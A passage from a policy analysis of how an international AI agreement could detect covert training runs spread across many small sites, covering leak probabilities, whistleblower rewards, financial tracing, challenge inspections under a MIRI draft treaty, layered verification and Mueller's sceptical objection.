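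Grimes's rates are weak evidence, however. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three cases are secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that didn't, so the sample may make people look worse at keeping secrets than they are.

By contrast, another of Hagen's objections implies that p is too low. Grimes counted the whole workforce of each institution, although far fewer people could have known the secret. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, suggests that the number who knew at the NSA might have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, p would be 100 times higher, and the run with 898 people would have a 46% chance of exposure within two years. Grimes deliberately chose large numbers to favour the conspirators, which makes sense for debunking conspiracy theories but not for estimating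 how well an agreement would work.

Robbins also found a calculus error in the version of the model where the number of conspirators changes over time. Grimes (2016) fixed it in *Correction*, and the results for a constant number of people did not change. The formula still caps expected leaks at one per unit of time, so its answers for very large groups depend on whether the calculation uses years or weeks. In 2016, Grimes used years and found that 714,000 drug-company employees would almost certainly fail to keep a secret for 3.2 years. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) used weeks and got 45 weeks for 887,000 people, with almost the same leak rate. For a few hundred people, the choice of unit makes little difference.

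Hagen's most useful point is that one leak is often not enough. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, described the NSA's access to internet traffic in 2006, and two NSA employees also raised the alarm, but little happened until Snowden produced documents. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before succeeding in 1972. This objection is weaker for an arms-control agreement, because the informant has to convince a foreign intelligence service or an inspectorate rather than the public. Those bodies can check a tip against satellite images, purchase records or intercepted messages.

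### Rewards and protection for informants

A government can make a leak more likely by paying and protecting informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. According to Rahman, the programme has recovered billions of dollars.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar programme for reporting illegal chip exports, run by the Bureau of Industry and Security. According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the House version would pay 10% to 30% of any fine above $1 million, accept tips from people who are not US citizens, and let employees sue employers who retaliate. A House committee sent that bill to the full House in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Sen. Mark Warner's office announced in *Warner, Rounds Legislation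 to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) that the Senate had unanimously passed its version in May. Neither version had become law at that point.

The act would cover only export violations. An American company that bought its chips legally and trained a model at 34 secret sites would break no export rule, so its employees could not claim a reward. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs.

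Such a programme could pay well. If the fine equalled the cost of the hardware, an informant in the 34-site run would receive between $3 million and $9 million, and one in the two-site run between $160,000 and $480,000. But an informant promised a percentage of the fine gets nothing if the government never collects it, and a shell company whose only assets are confiscated chips may not be able to pay. A fixed reward from a public fund would be more reliable. The programme would also have to tell people what to look for, such as one employer running several similar rooms, since a single room is not a violation.

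For whistleblowers, protection matters as much as money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million of company equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but the dangers that worried Kokotajlo and others were not illegal. An agreement that banned large training runs would close part of this gap if each country wrote the ban into its own law.

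Rahman rates whistleblower programmes highly against private groups but low against governments, and considers them the countermeasure that burdens everyone else least. A programme run by one country has trouble reaching insiders in another. The informant would have to contact a foreign authority without being noticed, and could not spend the reward or sue for wrongful dismissal at home. The government could imprison the informant, and the informant's family would still be within its reach. Governments also have staff whose job is to keep secrets, and Hagen notes that intelligence operations seem to be exposed fairly rarely, considering how many must be under way.

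People do inform on secret state programmes, as Snowden did. An agreement could help informants by guaranteeing them asylum and payment abroad, and the MIRI draft provides incentives and legal protection for researchers who report secret projects. However, a rival government could use false informants to provoke inspections, so the authority would need a way to test tips before acting on them.

### Tracing money and equipment

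Purchases leave records with the seller, the bank and the shipper, even if everyone involved keeps quiet. By Rahman's cost formula, about half of the hardware budget goes on chips, and the rest pays for servers, networking and other equipment. If the organiser buys chips through an untraceable dealer, an investigator may still find the server order. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends asking data-centre suppliers for their documentation, because data centres contain many specialised parts besides the chips. This works less well for a 16-chip site, which can use standard servers and ordinary cooling equipment.

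Purchases also continue after the sites open. If one hardware failure in ten destroys a chip, the organiser of the largest run has to replace about 2,700 chips over two years. These purchases give investigators more chances to notice a buyer they missed the first time.

If each site has monthly bills for rent, electricity and internet access, a two-year run requires about 2,400 payments for 34 sites, 45,000 for 625 and 340,000 for 4,706. Each payment would look ordinary, so investigators would look for a common source of money behind companies that seem unrelated, as banks already do to detect money laundering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates financial intelligence as highly feasible and ready in less than a year, since it needs no new technology.

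Rahman considers the larger purchases easy to detect when a private organisation in a market economy makes them. This seems right for an organisation with no obvious reason to own $441 million of AI hardware. It is less convincing for a large AI company that already spends billions on chips, since auditors would have to check that every chip had reached a declared data centre. A $1.6 million purchase for two sites, however, is too ordinary to attract attention.

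Investigators could also watch people with rare skills. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacturing, and suggests confirming that they aren't working on secret projects. This could expose the central team, which the organiser needs however many sites there are. But dispersed training relies heavily on published methods, so the organiser may be able to use competent engineers who aren't being watched.

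Covert training is harder to detect when the organiser is a government. It can fund the project from a secret budget, order its banks not to ask questions and give the sites plausible owners. Foreign investigators must then rely on what crosses the border, such as imported chips and payments to overseas dealers, and on intelligence sources inside the country. A government that can use domestically made chips leaves even fewer traces abroad.

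### One large secret site

An organiser who wants to involve fewer people might do better to build one secret data centre. A single cluster of about 2,000 H100s could do the work of the 4,706-site run. At Meta's failure rate, it would have about one hardware failure a day, which a few resident technicians could handle. With the 20-person training team, the staff would be perhaps 30, compared with about 900 for the distributed run, and there would be one landlord instead of thousands.

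The leak model allows a rough comparison at 10²⁵ FLOP between 544 chips spread over 34 sites and about 200 chips in one building. With a q of 1%, the 34 sites have a 50% chance of staying hidden for two years. One building has the same chance if its q is 29%, so dispersal hides the run better only if the authority's annual chance of finding the building is higher than that. A chance that high is far from certain, because Scher and colleagues are unsure how easy it is to find even 1,000 chips.

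Larger buildings are easier to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible, to conceal. It traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and estimates that investigators could probably trace all but about a million. It uses that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, which is far too high a limit to exclude any of the runs discussed here.

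Disguising a site can also reduce its physical signature. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site would make sense only for an operator who cared more about concealment than cost and performance. According to the paper, a data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building would be much easier to set up, because deliveries and staff movements would look normal, though it may be easier to detect once it exists.

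A government with a choice would probably prefer the disguised building, at least for runs that would otherwise need hundreds of sites. Dispersal is easier to deny, because a room with 16 chips is legal under the MIRI draft until someone connects it to the others, whereas an undeclared building with 2,000 chips is a violation by itself.

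## Inspecting suspected sites and combining the methods

Suppose a technician reports an office with two servers, each holding eight H100s and running day and night. The owner has broken no rule in the MIRI draft, which exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents from registration. The authority has to find out whether these chips are training a model together with chips somewhere else.

If the suspect is a company, the police can ask a court for a search warrant. A judge will probably want more evidence than the presence of 16 legal chips, so investigators would first gather records from outside the room, such as who pays the rent, who sold the servers and where else the technician works. If the suspect is the government, foreign inspectors can't rely on that country's police or courts, so they need a right of access under a treaty.

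### What could link one room to others

The best evidence is probably the model. In DiLoCo, every site stores a full copy, and the copies are identical or nearly identical after each exchange. Two independent training runs would never produce the same 160 billion parameter values. If inspectors found the same unpublished model at two companies that claimed to have no connection, neither company could easily explain it.

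A copy of a model at one site is weaker evidence, because the owner can say it is a published model or a modified version of one. Inspectors can compare it with published models, since modified versions usually stay close to the original. If none match, they can test the model's capability. In Rahman's scenario, one site performs about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP a day, so in 100 days it could have used at most 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model. If the model performs like one trained with a hundred times as much, other chips must have done most of the training.

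| What inspectors find | What the owner can say | What would test the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A large model stored on the servers | It is a published model, or a modified copy | Comparison with published models, and a test of its abilities |
| Logs of regular exchanges with an outside address | The machines make backups or use a cloud service | Records from whoever runs the other end |
| Data that only low-communication training needs, such as the stored remainders of compressed updates | The engineers are trying out published methods | A matching model at a second site |
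| Servers bought with the same money as those at other sites | The lender has many borrowers | Evidence of who makes the companies' decisions |

An owner can encrypt or erase what is on the machines, so other people's records may matter more. Serial numbers are especially useful because inspectors can read them off the chips and the manufacturer can then look up the first buyer. Investigators can ask where the rest of that order went. MIRI expects that inspections may find evidence linking one site to the rest of a network, but says an organiser can make this difficult by disguising its traffic.

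A single ambiguous clue is not enough to show that a site is part of a covert run. Suppose one in 100 reported small sites belongs to a covert run, and inspectors find regular encrypted exchanges at 90% of covert sites and 5% of innocent ones. The chance that a site with such exchanges is covert is then 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests escalating in steps when findings are unclear. The authority could first ask for an explanation, then investigate the organisation more closely, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case it could demand that chips stay off during the inquiry. The paper also considers partial penalties for ambiguous violations, so that nobody can commit many that together amount to a serious one. Partial penalties suit dispersed training because each site is ambiguous by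 itself.

### Challenge inspections in the MIRI draft

Article X of the draft lets a country ask for an inspection of a suspected site if it has credible information about dangerous AI activities. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Executive Council considers the information. It can ask for more, drop the matter or approve an inspection, but approval requires consensus.
2. The country where the site is located must grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
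3. A team of inspectors whom both countries have approved carries out the inspection.
4. The inspectors tell the Council only what bears on the agreement.

Each country has to accept at most 20 inspections a year, a limit that the Council can change by consensus.

The consensus rule is the main weakness. The United States and China each have a veto on the Council, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, and these two governments are the most able to run a large covert project. The other side would still learn something from a refusal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation does. The draft could include an explicit provision to this effect.

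The draft also has a slower route for disputes. A country that receives a formal complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. This is sensible for a disagreement about a declared data centre, but a cheater could empty a room with two servers in that time, so a country with a good lead on such a site should ask for an inspection straight away.

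### Three precedents

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request one at "any facility or location" in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. This is much stronger than the MIRI rule because no single country can block a request. Yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, from 1997 to 2022. A country that requests one may reveal its intelligence sources, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

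Rahman offers a more active precedent, the inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities, and puts them at 18 a year from 2011 to 2022. But 18 was the most that the New START treaty allowed each side in a year, and the inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Inspectors visited bases that the other side had declared and checked what was there against the declaration. They had no right to make challenge inspections, such as entering an undeclared warehouse because they suspected that it held a missile.

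The closest precedent is less encouraging. In 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, used intelligence from member states to demand a special inspection of two undeclared sites in North Korea. The demand exposed the problem, but North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and never allowed the inspection.

### Twenty inspections against hundreds of rooms

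Limits of this size suit treaties that cover dozens of large bases. The table applies the MIRI limit to three of Rahman's runs, under the generous assumptions that every inspection finds and closes a real site, inspections are evenly spaced, and the organiser doesn't replace lost sites.

| Sites in the run | Time to inspect them all at 20 a year | Share of the planned computation done in 740 days |
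|---|---|---|
| 34 | 1.7 years | 43% |
| 625 | 31 years | 97% |
| 4,706 | 235 years | 99.6% |

Even the smallest of these runs would exceed the European threshold. The 34 sites would have performed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if left alone, and 43% of that is nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵. In practice, many tips would lead inspectors to innocent owners, and those would also count towards the 20 visits.

The limit applies only to international inspectors. A government that honestly enforces the agreement at home can search as many rooms as its courts allow, so the limit matters mainly when the government itself is suspected of violating the agreement.

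### Why inspectors should arrive everywhere at once

With Decoupled DiLoCo, the remaining sites keep training when one is closed, so closing one site of 34 slows the run by about 3%. Any site that holds a full replica can also supply a copy of the model, so an authority that shut 33 of the 34 would still leave the organiser with the model as it stood that day.

Each visit also warns the organiser, who can then move or erase the rest. For these reasons Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across the suspected network instead of doing them one at a time.

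The authority therefore has to watch the first site it finds quietly, without acting, until it has found most of the others. But the 34-site run performs about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP a week, so a three-month investigation would allow more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the MIRI draft's limit. Waiting makes sense early in a run, when the model isn't yet worth much, but near the end it would probably be better to close the sites the authority knows about.

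The draft agreement makes it difficult to inspect many sites at once. It requires access to "a suspected site", which suggests that each address counts as one inspection. If so, visiting 34 sites at once would exceed the yearly limit. The drafters could fix this by counting each investigation once, however many addresses it covers. They could also let the Council order a short pause at every suspected room. This would stop a covert run everywhere, while an innocent owner of 16 chips would lose a few days of computing, for which the agreement could provide compensation.

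### Rahman's ratings of the methods

Rahman uses judgement rather than measurement to rate six countermeasures on how well they would work against private groups and against governments, and on how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
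| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry plus location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Three of the six methods get a lower rating against governments, and each of these relies on an institution that a cheating government would control. Such a government can exempt its own sites from a bandwidth cap, enter false records in its registry and imprison an informant.

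The memory limit's rating stays the same, although a government could put more chips in a hidden room. Doing so would remove its best excuse, because exceeding the limit is itself a violation. The rating for inspections also stays the same, because treaty negotiators designed them for use against governments. However, "Medium" seems too high while the inspected country can veto the visit.

Rahman argues that the recommended methods are stronger together. The memory limit makes an organiser run more sites, which takes more staff, any of whom might talk. A registry pushes the organiser towards smuggled chips, which involve dealers and unusual payments. Inspectors can use a tip about one room to decide where to go, and the registry's staff can use the serial numbers found there to decide which sales to examine. Financial investigation also belongs in this combination, although Rahman leaves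 it out of the table.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a more systematic combination. It describes six *layers*, each of which should be able to check compliance without the others:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
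- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Each layer has four tasks. It must check that owners describe their declared computing accurately, that this computing follows the rules, that declared data centres do nothing else on the side, and that nobody has hidden chips. The paper points out that the whole scheme is only as strong as its weakest task, since a cheater will choose the one where the chance of getting caught is lowest:

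P(caught) ≈ the smallest of P₁, P₂, P₃ and P₄

If inspectors catch 95% of cheating in declared data centres but only 30% of hidden runs, a sensible cheater will hide chips and face a 30% risk of being caught. Better inspection of declared data centres would not increase that risk.

Detecting covert dispersed training falls under the fourth task, where the technical layers help least. Recording devices and sensors work only on chips that inspectors know about. For hidden chips, the paper relies instead on checking the location and ownership of random samples of chips, from factory to destruction, and on chips or servers locked against forbidden work. It suggests that people who use only a few chips could be exempt from these checks. Chips already in use don't have the locks and would be hard to track. For the next several years, the fourth task would therefore depend mostly on whistleblowers,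 interviews and intelligence agencies, plus whatever chip tracking was possible.

The paper treats inspections of suspected sites as a supplement, citing the success of dispersed training as one reason. Rahman rates inspections more highly, but the two views are compatible if inspections mainly confirm suspicions raised by other sources.

The scheme also aims only to detect the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, even if they are spread over many sites. The run with 625 sites falls within that range, but the 544 chips that reach 10²⁵ FLOP and the 32 that break the MIRI limit do not. A strict treaty would need closer checks than these layers are designed to provide.

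### Why the chances of detection don't simply multiply

If three layers were independent and each had a 30% chance of exposing a run, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

1 − (1 − 0.3)³ = 66%

The paper calls its layers "largely independent", but whistleblower programmes, interviews and, to some extent, intelligence agencies all depend on the same workforce. An organiser who chooses loyal staff weakens all three. Suppose there is an even chance that none of the staff will talk, and that otherwise each layer has an independent 60% chance of success. Each layer then has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) = 47%, compared with 66% if the layers were fully independent.

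The workforce may also shrink. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3, and warns that personnel-based methods will weaken if AI takes over more of the engineering. Technicians who visit the sites would be harder for AI to replace, which gives the authority some advantage against dispersed runs.

One government may run the chip registry, the whistleblower hotline and the checks on bank payments. These are three separate chances to catch a company training covertly. If the government itself is the organiser, all three fail together, and only methods that outsiders control could still detect the training.

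The same mistake can make an authority too sure that it has found a violation. A hotline, an intelligence agency and an allied government may each report the same site because the same person spoke to all of them. Those reports are only one piece of evidence, and a rival government might have planted the informant. Investigators should look for evidence from a separate source, such as a purchase record, before they ask for an inspection.

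### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. His *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) argues that "AI" is a label for applications of ordinary computing, which rests on devices, networks, data and software. Proposals to govern AI therefore become proposals to govern all four, and no state has authority over the whole system. He considers such plans either unworkable or dependent on extraordinary concentrations of power. The Living Library's *It's just distributed computing*, a summary of a related paper, concludes that governing AI "means total control of distributed computing". Mueller would regulate particular uses of machine learning instead.

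Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Ansari thinks large training runs could become less physically visible within a decade if dispersed training keeps improving.

Scher and colleagues point out that today's AI chips are easy to tell from phone or laptop chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised arithmetic units, and that very few companies can make them. An authority can therefore track these chips without watching everyone's computers. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that computing power can be governed because it is detectable, excludable (governments can deny chips to particular people) and quantifiable. Spreading chips across many sites makes them harder to detect, but it affects excludability and quantifiability much less, since a covert organiser still has to obtain a definite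 number of scarce chips.

The two sides also disagree about where the danger lies. Rules on particular uses are enough if harm comes from what people do with a model they sell or operate openly. Such rules would do little about a secret model. They would also come too late if, as Scher and colleagues think, creating a sufficiently capable model is itself the danger.

Mueller is right that the controls tend to spread. The MIRI draft begins with chips but also limits the network speeds between them and restricts research into better training software, including methods for dispersed training. It bans publishing or teaching the most sensitive research. These controls cover three of Mueller's four components, although only for a narrow part of computing. How long they stay narrow depends on the research restrictions. If those failed and household computers became powerful enough to matter, an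 agreement would have to monitor everyone, as Mueller fears, or stop trying to limit training.
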